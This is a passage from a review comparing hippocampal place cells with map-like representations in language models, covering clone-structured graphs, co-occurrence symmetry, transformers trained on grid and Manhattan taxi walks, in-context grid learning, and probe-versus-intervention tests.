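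The model accounts for more than a dozen findings in a similar way, including cells that respond to which lap a rat is running and place fields that repeat in similar alleys. It also predicts that place fields will be larger on a checkerboard floor than on a randomly patterned one, because the same local sequences recur all over the checkerboard. Nobody had tested this prediction when the paper was written.

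In one comparison, the model did not match the rat data. Earlier experimenters had found that rats' place fields repeat in two identical rooms that face the same way, but not in two that face opposite ways. The model's fields repeated in both cases. They became distinct only after the researchers retrained the model on the rotated rooms with an asymmetric connection, or gave it a compass signal. Rats probably keep track of their heading, which would give their place cells information beyond sequences of local views and turns.

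A second case fits the model but gives it limited support. Duvelle and colleagues locked doors between four connected rooms. The rats changed their routes but their place fields stayed the same, so Duvelle and colleagues concluded that place cells do not encode how the rooms connect. Raju and colleagues reply that the activity of the copies can encode location while the links between them encode how the rooms connect. In their simulation, the fields also stayed the same after a door closed. However, they changed the links directly, so the simulation doesn't show how an animal would learn about the door. Their reply also makes the theory harder to test with recordings of place fields alone, because only the links change.

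### Remapping as a guess about hidden states

A related theory explains remapping without deriving place from sequences. Sanders, Wilson and Gershman (2020), in *Hippocampal remapping as hidden state inference*, assume that the animal has one map for each "hidden state" of the world, such as each room it believes it has visited. It never observes the state directly and has to infer it from cues:

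P(state | cues) ∝ P(cues | state) × P(state)

The first term on the right measures how well a state predicts the current cues, and the second is how probable the state was beforehand. The animal can also conclude that it is in a state it has never encountered, though the theory favours explanations with few states. Each map is active in proportion to the probability of its state.

Sanders and colleagues illustrated this with four cues. Their model first received 20 observations in which every cue had a value near 0. If all four cues stayed at 0, the model assigned the next observation to the familiar state, so the old map would remain active. If all four changed to 1, it inferred a new state, which corresponds to a completely new map. Changing one or two cues left the assignment uncertain. Sanders and colleagues equate this uncertainty with partial remapping, in which some place cells keep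 their fields and others do not. This would explain why experimenters who remove one cue at a time rarely find a single cue that controls the map.

The clone-structured graph also infers hidden states, but on a finer scale. Sanders and colleagues treat a whole environment with an existing map as one state, whereas Raju and colleagues treat each observation in its context as a state and build the map from the links between states. The two theories also explain partial remapping differently. George and colleagues produced it in the clone-structured graph by stopping training early, before the copies for different rooms had fully separated. In a fully trained model, uncertainty produced rate remapping instead. Sanders and colleagues assume that place fields exist within each environment, so only the clone-structured graph challenges the idea that place is basic.

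### Watching the states separate

If the hippocampus splits similar observations by context, its activity in identical-looking places should start out similar and diverge with learning. Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025), in *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, looked for this divergence by following thousands of cells in each of 11 mice over days or weeks of training.

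The mice ran along a 230-centimetre virtual corridor. A pattern near the start showed whether water would be available at the nearer or farther of two marked zones. Everything else looked the same on both kinds of trial, and four stretches of the corridor had the same grey walls throughout training. In most mice, activity in the four grey stretches was moderately similar in the first session and clearly less similar by the third. Activity on near-reward and far-reward trials then separated, usually first in the stretch before the far zone and later in the stretch before the near zone. By the end, these activity patterns were almost uncorrelated.

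In most mice, activity at each end of the corridor remained similar across the two kinds of trial. A mouse at the start has not yet seen the pattern, and the pattern no longer matters once the mouse has drunk the water. The graph would merge states in exactly these places, because the two kinds of trial have the same future there.

Sun and colleagues trained several models on the same sequence of observations. The clone-structured graph separated the states in the same order as the average mouse. Some recurrent networks also separated the states, but in a different order. Transformers predicted the next observation accurately without forming separate states. Because several mechanisms can produce separate states, the order in which the states separate is better evidence for the graph than the final result. But the mouse order is an average over 11 animals that varied considerably.

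In another test with three of the mice, the researchers occasionally lengthened the grey stretches. On near-reward trials, cells that normally fired just before the first zone kept firing throughout the extra length. On far-reward trials, activity moved ahead to the pattern for the stretch before the far zone, then jumped back when the mouse saw the near zone. An estimate of which part of the task the mouse is in explains all three results. A count of distance could explain only the move ahead, because the near zone was now as far from the indicator pattern as the far zone normally was.

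Bingman (2025), in *Emergence of orthogonal hippocampal representations during spatial learning*, recalls that for more than 20 years after the discovery of place cells, researchers seemed determined to attribute almost all of the cells' firing to position. Data from the 1990s onwards showed that the cells respond to much more than position. The findings of Sun and colleagues fit that later evidence, but their corridor favours a sequence theory because a mouse can only run forwards along it and so experiences it as a sequence. The experiment doesn't test whether the same learning could produce a map of an open room.

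### From word counts to waves

In an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2022), *Treating space as a sequence*, George explains the hidden copies with the word "bank", which can mean the side of a river or a place for money. The model would learn a different copy for each meaning. Static word embeddings can't do this because they have one vector per word. But the counts of neighbouring words they learn from are enough to produce a map, according to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*.

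The argument begins with a table that has a row and a column for every word. Each entry measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

M(i, j) ≈ log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and P(i) and P(j) are their overall frequencies. Earlier work had shown that common embedding methods learn word vectors whose dot products approximate the entries in the table M.

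If the table's entry for two place names depends only on the distance between the places, moving every place the same distance in the same direction leaves the table unchanged. This property is called translation symmetry. If the places are also evenly spaced and the space has no edges, each number in the vectors must rise and fall as a wave across space.

Four villages on a ring road are enough to show this. Let each have a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each neighbour and 0.25 with the village opposite. In the order North, East, South, West, the table is:

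| | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| East | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| South | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| West | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

The vectors come from the table's eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is a list of numbers, one for each village, and multiplying it by the table scales every number by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. For example, multiplying the list 1, 0, −1, 0 by the row for North gives 1 − 0.25, or 0.75, and multiplying it by the row for East gives 0.5 − 0.5, or 0. The full result is 0.75, 0, −0.75, 0, which is the original list with an eigenvalue of 0.75.

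The table has four such patterns, with eigenvalues of 2.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25. Scaling each pattern to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the villages' vectors:

| Village | Constant (2.25) | Wave 1 (0.75) | Wave 2 (0.75) | Alternating (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.25 |
| East | 0.75 | 0 | 0.61 | −0.25 |
| South | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0 | 0.25 |
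| West | 0.75 | 0 | −0.61 | −0.25 |

The constant column is the same for every village, so it carries no information about location. The middle pair puts the villages on a circle in the right order. If the ring road has a radius of one kilometre, a linear probe can multiply wave 1 by 1.63 to get each village's distance north of the centre, and wave 2 by the same number to get its distance east. The probe's R² is 1, although the table contained only similarities.

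The two waves have the same eigenvalue, so any rotation or mirror image of the circle fits the table equally well. The similarities therefore determine which villages are neighbours, but not which way is north or whether the order runs clockwise. The probe learns both the direction and the order, along with the scale in kilometres, from the coordinates that the researcher supplies.

### How well real places fit

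Real places are unevenly spaced, and a country has edges, so the waves are less regular. The researchers built a table of similarities between the 48 adjoining US states, in which each similarity depended only on the distance between the states' centres. The strongest patterns varied slowly across the country, for instance from one coast to the other. Similar patterns appeared in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

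The researchers made this comparison and chose the table's two parameters by eye, though they report that other parameter values give similar patterns. They omitted Gemma's strongest pattern because it separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest. Geography was therefore not the largest source of variation in the model's activations, even for this short list of states.

The theory also explains a result from Gurnee and Tegmark, whose probes needed few components to put places in rough order but many to reach a high R². Latitude increases steadily from south to north, and a few long waves can add up to a rough slope. Making the slope straight takes many shorter waves, which are weaker and so come later among the components. The researchers derive that, on a regular two-dimensional grid, halving the unexplained variance takes about four times as many components.

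The fit to the whole world is less certain. US states share a country and a language, whereas two nearby towns on opposite sides of a border may rarely appear in the same text. Barenholtz found that averaged GloVe vectors barely ordered places within countries. If distance alone governed co-occurrence, the vectors should have done better, although averaging the words in a name also loses information. At world scale, the geography in static vectors may combine smooth waves with blocks for countries and languages.

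### Months that never occur together

A map of places might survive even if place names never occurred near each other. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* tested a version of this with the months of the year, whose vectors form a circle in calendar order. The researchers took the co-occurrence table for the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia and set every month–month entry to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance. They then computed new vectors with 1,000 numbers per word. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the products of their vectors closely matched the deleted entries.

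The information survived because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The researchers describe this with a hidden variable, the time of year t. Each word i has a favoured time tᵢ, and its probability rises and falls around it:

P(i | t) = P(i) × [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

The function g is highest at zero, so the word is most common at its favoured time. If two words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives:

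P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) × [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

K depends only on the time between the seasons most associated with the two words, so translation symmetry follows from the hidden variable and holds for every seasonal word. Deleting the month–month entries changes only 144 of the table's 625 million numbers. Each word's vector has only 1,000 numbers, so the vectors capture the table's largest patterns, which thousands of words contribute to, and cannot reproduce such a small gap.

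A smaller test supports this explanation. After the deletion, the twelve months plus ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the months plus the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

The researchers expect geography to behave the same way but did not test this by deleting place names. If they are right, Lyon could end up near Paris even when the texts never mention the two together, because both names occur near French surnames, rivers and dishes. This makes word association a stronger alternative explanation to an internal map, since removing the obvious associations would not rule it out. It also makes "only word association" an odd way to dismiss the result, because the associations agree with one another as a result of where the places are.

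### One calculation for rooms and words

The two theories come from different fields, but *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* connects them in its discussion. Adding a few waves that run in different directions can produce the hexagonal firing pattern of grid cells. The paper suggests that a network would form such waves by itself if it were trained to predict an animal's next position from past journeys, described as a series of landmarks as in the work of Raju and colleagues, but it does not train one.

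Haga, Oseki and Fukai (2025), in *A unified neural representation model for spatial and conceptual computations*, work out a closely related connection in detail. They begin with the successor representation, a measure from reinforcement learning of how often an agent at location s can expect to visit location s′ in the near future. After a correction for how often the agent visits each location overall, it becomes:

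SI(s, s′) = log [Σ γᵗ P(s now, s′ after t steps) / (P(s) P(s′))]

The sum runs over future steps, and γ is slightly less than 1, so later visits count for less. If the locations are words, this is the same logarithm as in the word table, except that it counts nearby words differently. It includes only the words that come later, while the word table usually counts neighbours on both sides equally.

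Haga and colleagues applied the same method to random walks in a square room and to text from Wikipedia. When they required the code's units to be uncorrelated, about 28% of units in the room had grid-like patterns. When they instead required few units to be active at once, the units had compact fields like those of place cells. The same walks produced units resembling grid cells or place cells, depending on a constraint unrelated to where the agent went. In the text, many units responded to groups of related words, such as words about presidents.

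The code could also guide movement. An agent that used it to choose each step took close to the shortest route to its goal. On the ring road, for example, a traveller going from North to South could do without coordinates by moving to a neighbour that is more similar to South than North is. East has a similarity of 0.5 with South, compared with 0.25 for North, so the traveller could move to East and reach South on the next step.

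However, Haga and colleagues gave each location in their room a distinct state from the start, much as each word in a text has its own spelling. Their model did not have to learn that two identical grey walls are in different places, which is the problem that the clone-structured graph solves.

### Does a sequence learner lack a map?

A hidden copy has a place field without encoding any coordinates, so a place field is weak evidence that a cell encodes them. Even if sequences are enough to produce place fields, the hippocampus may still have a map, depending on how the copies are connected. In the clone-structured graph, they form a network of locations joined by possible steps, which Raju and colleagues themselves call a cognitive map.

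The network also supports shortcuts and detours, which Tolman's cognitive map was meant to explain, as Nalluru and colleagues recount. George and colleagues gave their model separate walks through two overlapping rooms. The model joined them into a single graph and could plan a route from one room to the other, although the agent had never made that journey. In another test, the agent walked partway around the edge of a new room with the same layout as a familiar one. The model planned a shortcut through squares the agent had not visited, and found another route when the researchers blocked it.

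The second shortcut worked because the model had already learned the layout from the familiar room. A map with distances and directions would not need this help. A rat that walks three metres east and then four metres north through a place unlike any it has known could use a coordinate map to work out that its starting point is five metres away in a straight line, and head there across ground it has never seen. A graph built only from the rat's own steps has no links across that ground, so its shortest route is the seven-metre path back the way the rat came. The clone-structured graph is a map of routes, whereas O'Keefe and Nadel described a map of distances and directions. Raju and colleagues' theory weakens the case for coordinates in the hippocampus much more than the case for a map.

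Learning to predict sequences does not always produce a usable map of routes. Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning*, trained transformers on random walks through rooms of 300 squares with only four different observations. They then took two points on a new walk and asked for a shorter route between them. Some of the transformers had an added layer that made them summarise each moment as one of a limited set of states. The researchers built a graph from these states and gave it to a standard route-finding program.

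| Model | Next observation correct | Shorter route found |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 99.0% | 29.5% |
| With discrete states, predicting one step ahead | 98.9% | 6.6% |
| With discrete states, predicting three steps ahead | 99.1% | 99.6% |

All three models predicted almost perfectly. The one-step version merged different squares that had identical neighbours, so its graph contained shortcuts that did not exist in the room. The version that predicted three steps ahead had to separate those squares. The ordinary transformer's low score is harder to interpret because it had no graph to search. Its score came from sampling 100 random continuations of the walk and checking whether any seemed to reach the goal, a test that a transformer with a good internal map might also fail.

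A more direct test is to compare the links a model learns between locations with the real ones. Nikzad, Sarbishegi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs*, using a version of the clone-structured graph that learns from images. Each location had a handwritten digit, shown as a new image on every visit, and many locations shared the same digit. In four such environments, most of the learned links joined adjacent locations, and the model found most of the real links. The researchers used the true layout to score the graph but not to train it. Such a score measures whether the learned structure matches the space, which a place field or a probe's R² does not.

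The same distinction applies to word vectors. If co-occurrence can produce a circle of villages, a probe that recovers their coordinates does not show that the model stores coordinates. The circle still puts the right neighbours in the right order, unlike a list of unrelated countries, but its distances are less accurate. Using all four numbers in each vector, neighbouring villages are 1 apart and opposite villages only 1.22 apart, although the road between opposite villages is twice as long as the road between neighbours. By the standards used for the hippocampus, such vectors are map-like in the looser sense of preserving neighbours but not distances.

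## Transformers trained on walks through known grids and cities

Word associations alone can produce map-like vectors, so it is hard to tell whether a model tested on the names of real cities has learned anything more. Some researchers therefore train transformers from scratch on walks through a grid or a street network. Like a rat in a maze, the model follows a path, and the researchers know its true position at every step. They can also lead it to the same position by another route, or describe the same layout in other words, and check whether its representation of that position stays the same.

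### Random walks and shortest paths on a grid

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 small, a transformer with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, on walks through grids of 4 by 4 squares. Each walk alternated between the names of squares and moves, as in "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". The two-letter names were new in every walk, so the model could not memorise where a name belonged and had to work out the layout for each walk.

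The "foraging" model learned to continue random walks of 120 steps. A shortest-path model received a walk that visited all 16 squares exactly once, followed by a start and a goal, and had to produce a shortest path between them. Baumgartner and colleagues then trained a copy of the shortest-path model further on the same task, but used random walks of 10 to 50 steps to describe the grid.

The foraging model predicted a valid next step 98.3% of the time on 5 by 5 grids, which it had never seen. The shortest-path model solved every problem of the kind it had trained on, but only 3.6% of problems that required crossing a 5 by 5 grid from one edge to the other, and none when the description had a different length. Further training on random walks raised its average accuracy on 5 by 5 grids to 42%. The two models' scores are not directly comparable, because continuing a walk is easier than producing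 a whole path, but the shortest-path model's accuracy fell strikingly after small changes to its own task.

The foraging model's accuracy also varied with the length of the walk. It was 100% after two or three steps, dropped to 71% at around 11 steps and recovered to more than 96% after 30. Early in a walk, the model tended to reverse the last move, which is always possible and leads to a square already named in the walk. This tendency had faded by the time accuracy recovered. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that the model switches from a simple rule to a map once the walk has covered enough of the grid, and that accuracy dips during the switch.

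A linear probe for the squares' coordinates reached an R² of 0.15 in the first layer and about 0.93 by layer 8. The directions in the activations that represented the horizontal and vertical coordinates were almost perpendicular, like the axes of a map. In the last two layers, the activations were instead grouped by available moves, so that the four central squares, for example, merged into a single cluster. The model therefore seems to compute location first and then convert it into possible moves.

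The shortest-path model had no such map. It gave nearly the same activations to squares that mirrored each other across the middle of the grid. The model with further training had a grid pattern, but it stayed noisy.

Because the names are arbitrary, the foraging model's probe cannot be detecting countries or vocabulary. But the input includes every move, and subtracting the number of moves west from the number of moves east gives the horizontal distance from the start. A probe could therefore decode coordinates, at least relative to the starting square, from a network that only kept such counts. The R² of 0.93 does not show whether later layers use a stored location or the list of moves.

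### Erasing the route

A treadmill separates location from route because the rat runs while staying in one place. Baumgartner and colleagues separated the two in a network by deleting the record of the moves partway through the network's computation.

The researchers gave the foraging model loops such as "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST". The next square has to be "aa", but the model can predict this only by combining all four moves. They set the activations of every move except the last to zero at the input to a chosen layer, and left the activations of the squares' names unchanged. The model would still answer correctly if earlier layers had already stored the result with the squares, but not if the remaining layers had to compute the position from the list of moves.

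For loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was near zero when the deletion came in the early layers and 100% when it came at layer 8 or later, which is also where the probe's accuracy peaked. Accuracy on two-step loops, which only go out and back, recovered completely by layer 2, consistent with the simple reversal rule. In both shortest-path models, accuracy improved only gradually with depth, and the models depended on the record of moves in all 12 layers.

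The foraging model computes position from a sequence, but from layer 8 onward it no longer needs the original sequence. Baumgartner and colleagues also plotted activations from 1,000 walks through 3 by 3 grids. Activations for the same position were similar across walks, even though the routes and the names of the squares differed.

The deletion test can't establish on its own that the model stores coordinates, because it leaves the squares' activations intact, and earlier layers could have copied each move into the square that followed it. If the activations at "dd" encoded that it lies south of "cc", that information would survive the deletion just as well as coordinates would, and later layers could still add up the moves. The probe makes coordinates more likely, but the test doesn't show that the model finds its answer from the same coordinates that the probe reads.

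The comparison between models is also imperfect, because the researchers tested the foraging model on loops and the others on shortest paths. A transformer never encounters activations of zero in training, so a wrong answer might reflect general disruption as well as lost information. The foraging model's success from layer 8 is therefore more informative than the other models' failures. Baumgartner and colleagues caution that a 16-square grid and a small network may not be representative, and say they have not explained why the shortest-path models are so brittle.

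### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In an earlier experiment, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) represented Manhattan's street network as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. They trained transformers on sequences that gave a taxi ride's origin and destination, followed by moves such as "N" or "SW". One model learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths with random variations in the length of each street, and a third from random walks.

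All three models did well on the usual tests. Their top-ranked move was legal almost 100% of the time, and a linear probe identified the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases. Vafa and colleagues doubted that legal moves prove much, and gave the example of a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

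They therefore tested whether the models treated two routes to the same intersection as equivalent. A taxi that goes north and then east can end up at the same corner as one that goes east and then north, and if both have the same destination, the same onward journeys are legal. In this "compression" test, they sampled continuations after one route and checked whether the model gave each move a probability of more than 1% after the other. Splitter cells raise a similar question about whether the hippocampal code for a spot depends on how the animal reached it.

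The random-walk model scored 0.50 out of 1 on this test, and the other two scored 0.10 or less. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes, adding a false street only when a route could not fit the real ones. The resulting map had streets that pointed in impossible directions and crossed over others. For comparison, they drew a map from correct routes in which they had changed moves at random, at the same error rate as the model. This map was much closer to the real one, so random errors at this rate did not explain the result.

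Detours caused further failures. When the researchers replaced 1% of moves with other legal ones, the share of valid rides from the shortest-path model fell from 99% to 69%. With 75% of moves replaced at random, that model completed no valid rides, while the random-walk model still completed 74%. The random-walk model's share fell to 51% when each replacement was the legal move to which it assigned the lowest probability. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were far from recovering the street map, even though position was decodable.

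### A good map, unreliably used

Later researchers questioned whether these tests measured the map itself. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers helped substantially on the taxi task, while widening them made little difference. It also replaced the origins and destinations used for evaluation, so that rides would not require longer planning than those in training. Otherwise, a model with a good map could fail because the destination was too far away.

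*World Modeling in Transformers* then examined the activations of Vafa's own random-walk model. The researchers averaged the activations from many visits to each intersection, then identified the taxi's position in new rides by finding the closest average. At layer 18, this method was correct 99.7% of the time. They also trained a probe to predict which intersection a move would lead to, and it was right for 89.2% of the legal moves tested at intersections left out of its training. Predicting where streets lead is closer to recovering a map than predicting coordinates is.

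The compression test was misleading. The researchers inspected 146 pairs of routes, of which 94 failed the test. In every pair, the activations after both routes identified the same, correct intersection. When the researchers kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and moved only the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, but the model's position at the end of the routes was still decodable in almost every case. The code for position therefore survived a change of route, and most failures arose later, during the long continuations.

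The reconstructed map had a similar problem. The rides used to reconstruct it had a median distance of 32 moves between origin and destination, compared with 9 in training. Most of the illegal moves came when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go, which almost never happened in the training data. At that stage, the signal for the current intersection became weak. Because the codes for different intersections overlap, the code for a wrong intersection could become stronger than the code for the right one and favour a move that was legal only at the wrong intersection.

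When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The success rate with detours rose from 63% to 72%, so unreliable position tracking explains only part of Vafa's result.

*World Modeling in Transformers* also ran a deletion test, on rides of 27 to 34 moves. Removing the information about which moves the taxi had made lowered the accuracy of decoding its position only from 99.8% to 99.0%, but removing the position codes stored at earlier steps lowered it to 14.8%. Accuracy was 60% when only the most recent of these codes was kept and 92% when the last six were kept. The model evidently updates a running estimate of the taxi's position instead of recomputing it from all the moves. Baumgartner and colleagues had deleted only the moves in their small-grid test, so they could not show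 that the model relied on stored positions.

The kind of route in the training data made a large difference. The first two columns of results below come from Vafa and colleagues, and the last two come from *World Modeling in Transformers*. That paper counted an intersection as reliably identified if the closest average was right on at least 90% of visits.

| Training routes | Position decoded by a trained probe | Compression score | Intersections reliably identified | Next intersection predicted |
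|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Varied shortest paths | 92% | 0.05 | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99.6% | 89.2% |

The three models appear to represent position almost equally well when measured with a trained probe. They differ much more when their activations are compared with plain averages, and their street predictions differ just as much. The trained probe probably shows a smaller difference because it can pick out a weak signal and ignore everything else.

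Random walks may help because they bring the taxi to the same intersection by many routes, so the model benefits from treating those routes alike. But the random-walk model also trained on 4.7 billion tokens, compared with 120 million for the shortest-path model. The model trained on varied shortest paths had 1.7 billion tokens and the same architecture as the random-walk model, yet did no better overall than the shortest-path model, so the amount of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Results from the small grid also suggest this, since both kinds of model there trained on a million examples.

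### Maps that form within a prompt

A large language model can also encounter a new layout without further training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", on a 4 by 4 grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long random walk over the grid, written as a list of words without directions. The model gradually learned to continue the list with grid neighbours of the last word.

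Park and colleagues averaged each word's activations over recent parts of the walk and plotted the averages along their two main directions of variation. After enough of the walk, the words formed a grid. The researchers also summed the squared distances between the activations of all pairs of neighbouring words. This sum reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, so they proposed that the model first arranges the words into the right structure and then uses it to predict. They compared the result with brain scans of people who saw random walks over pictures, which showed a similar structure in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex.

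The new layout did not always replace what the model already knew. When the words were days of the week arranged in a ring out of order, the two strongest directions in the model's activations still showed the normal week, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Yet the model predicted the new neighbours well, so the largest pattern in its activations did not reflect the task it was doing.

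*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. Transformers contain attention heads that predict "sand" after "apple" if "sand" followed "apple" earlier. In a random walk, the next word is always a neighbour, so this copying gives valid answers without a map. Switching off the 32 heads most involved in finding earlier matches lowered accuracy from about 90% to 40%, while switching off 32 random heads lowered it only to about 85%.

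The copying rule relies on other heads that add information about the previous word to the current one, and this mixing can produce the grid by itself. Suppose six words form a ring and start with unrelated vectors of length 1, so the dot product of any two is 0. If half of each neighbour's vector is then added to every word, a word's dot product is 1 with an adjacent word, 0.25 with a word two places away and 0 with the word opposite. Similarity depends only on distance around the ring, the condition that put the four villages on a circle. Arditi made the same calculation with 16 random vectors on a grid, and the grid appeared after one round of mixing.

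Switching off the heads that carry information from the previous word also disrupted the grid in Llama, while switching off the matching heads left the grid intact even though accuracy collapsed. This suggests that the grid is a by-product of word order. Arditi acknowledges that real attention heads transform what they copy and that the simple account does not explain why the grid takes so long to appear.

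Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that the model does both. They alternated between walks on a grid and walks on a ring that used the same 16 words, and found the two layouts in separate directions of the activations. They reason that copying would have blended the layouts. But blending would add the neighbours from both layouts to each word, and patterns added together can still separate along different directions. Their measure of how close neighbours lie also did not improve with a longer prompt, going from 0.785 to 0.828 (lower means closer).

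In a further test, they transferred the activation of the final word from a grid prompt to a ring prompt. The model then favoured grid neighbours, including pairs that had never occurred in the ring prompt. But these pairs would almost certainly have occurred in the grid prompt, so the transferred activation could have contained an answer the model had already copied. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations also shifted predictions towards the grid by about 45% of the full difference. This is better evidence for a general signal about the layout, but the addition worked much less well for pairs missing from the ring prompt.

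A model that has learned a map should be able to use it for more than continuing the walk that produced it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four open models from the Gemma and OLMo families. The models reliably continued a walk placed at the start of their own reply, but often failed when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The activations reflected the layout equally well in both cases. The copying explanation fits this result, because a rule that looks up the current word has nothing to match when the current token is a formatting marker.

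Lepori and colleagues then followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two squares below it, and asked the models to apply the rule to a new word. The models got at most about 40% right on a 4 by 4 grid. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates instead, some models got more than 75% right, so the rule was not the main difficulty. The models' representations of the same words also reflected the layout less well in the examples than in the walk, even though the change of context was modest.

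Models that reason in text before they answer did better on words arranged in a line. The best of those tested, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, still failed on grids, though Gemini solved the same problems when the prompt described the grid. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 date from 2025, so the results may not hold for their successors.

### The same grid in different formats

In *From Text to Space*, Martorell (2025) tested the effect of wording by using six formats to describe a 5 by 5 grid that contained an agent and a goal. Two gave coordinates, two drew the grid with symbols or words, and two described it in prose. The model had to move the agent to the goal one step at a time. All six formats contained the same information, but Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 66% of trials with its best coordinate format and in at most 30% with any drawn or prose format.

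Linear probes recovered the positions of the agent and the goal from the activations in every format, which is not surprising, since the prompt states both positions. But a probe trained on one format usually failed on another, with R² values so far below zero that Martorell cut off the plot's colour scale at −15. At that value, the typical error is four times the standard deviation of the true values. Such large errors may mean that changing the format shifts all the activations by a roughly constant amount, which could make the probes fail even if the formats shared part of their spatial code. Probes transferred better between formats of the same type, especially in the last layer.

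Martorell also looked for units that resembled place cells. In each format, hundreds to thousands of units per layer were correlated with the agent being in a particular square, but no unit was correlated with the same square in all six formats. The apparent place cells may have responded to pieces of text, such as a certain pair of digits. Some units did follow more general features in all six formats, with 448 following the agent's horizontal position, 258 its vertical position and 373 whether it was at the edge. These counts are far higher than chance would produce.

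The units that tracked the agent's position in all formats may be the most abstract part of the code, but silencing them did not reduce the model's success rate with coordinates (62%, compared with 59% for the intact model).

### Place fields in a recurrent network

Units that fire in one location do emerge in some artificial networks. In *Time Makes Space*, Wang, Di Tullio and colleagues (2024) used a recurrent network, whose units feed their activity back to one another, to model CA3, a part of the hippocampus with many such connections. A simulated animal wandered through a room in which many sensory signals varied smoothly from place to place. The network received noisy, incomplete versions of these signals, but no coordinates, and learned to restore the complete set.

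With typical settings, about 10% of the units were active, and about 80% of these had a spatial information score above 5, compared with 0.29 for the sensory signals. Under the formula used for rats, a cell that fired evenly over one thirty-second of a room and nowhere else would score 5. Wang and colleagues explain that each useful unit responds to a limited range of sensory experience. Nearby places provide similar experiences, so that range corresponds to a compact area of the floor.

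They attribute the fields to the continuity of experience over time. In the simulation, however, experience changes gradually because the signals vary smoothly across the room and the animal moves continuously. Their explanation of the compact patches therefore depends mainly on smoothness in space. Similarly, neighbouring views produced place fields in networks that recognise objects. Unlike the clone-structured graph, this network does not have to distinguish places that look identical.

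Unlike those object recognisers, the network reproduced remapping. After training in a second room, 39 of the units with clear fields had stopped firing, 94 had started and 130 fired in both rooms, many of them in a new location. When the animal returned to the first room, the original fields came back. Between rooms, the recurrent connections changed much more than the connections from the senses. Wang and colleagues therefore predict that if experimenters blocked the recurrent connections in CA3, place fields would still form, but the old fields would not return when the animal went back to a familiar room.

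## Interventions that test whether the map is used

Researchers can often decode information that the rest of a brain or network ignores. Suppose an activation contains two numbers that both equal a city's latitude, but later layers use only one of them. A probe could rely on either number and reach an R² of 1. To find out which one the later layers use, a researcher has to change each number separately and check whether the output changes.

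Language models do contain unused information of this kind. When Martorell silenced the units that tracked an agent's position in all six formats, the agent still reached its goal about as often. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process images, points out that linear probes often find features with no causal role. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), the activations for different modes of reasoning formed separate groups, but the groups reflected the format of the tasks. Pushing activations from one group towards another had no more effect than random pushes of the same size.

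### Stimulating a few place cells

If place cells guide behaviour, activating them in the wrong place should make an animal act as if it were somewhere else. Robinson, Descamps and colleagues tested this in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* (2020), using mice running along a two-metre virtual track with their heads held still. To get sugar water, a mouse had to stop in a reward zone that began at 160 centimetres, wait three seconds and lick at least three times. A trial failed if the mouse licked more than ten times outside the zone or ran into the far wall.

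The researchers had added two proteins to the mice's hippocampal cells. One glowed when a cell was active, and the other made the cell fire under laser light. In each session they recorded about 600 cells, of which 141 on average had place fields. They chose one group to stimulate, which was place cells for the reward zone, place cells for a zone near the start, or cells without place fields. A laser activated the chosen cells for about a second whenever the mouse passed the 105-centimetre mark.

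Stimulating the reward-zone cells made the mice lick more at that point, 55 centimetres too early. On average only about 15 of the targeted cells responded, and licking increased more in sessions with more responding cells. The mice did not lick more when the laser activated start-zone cells or cells without place fields. General excitation is unlikely to explain the extra licking, since more cells responded in the sessions that targeted cells without place fields.

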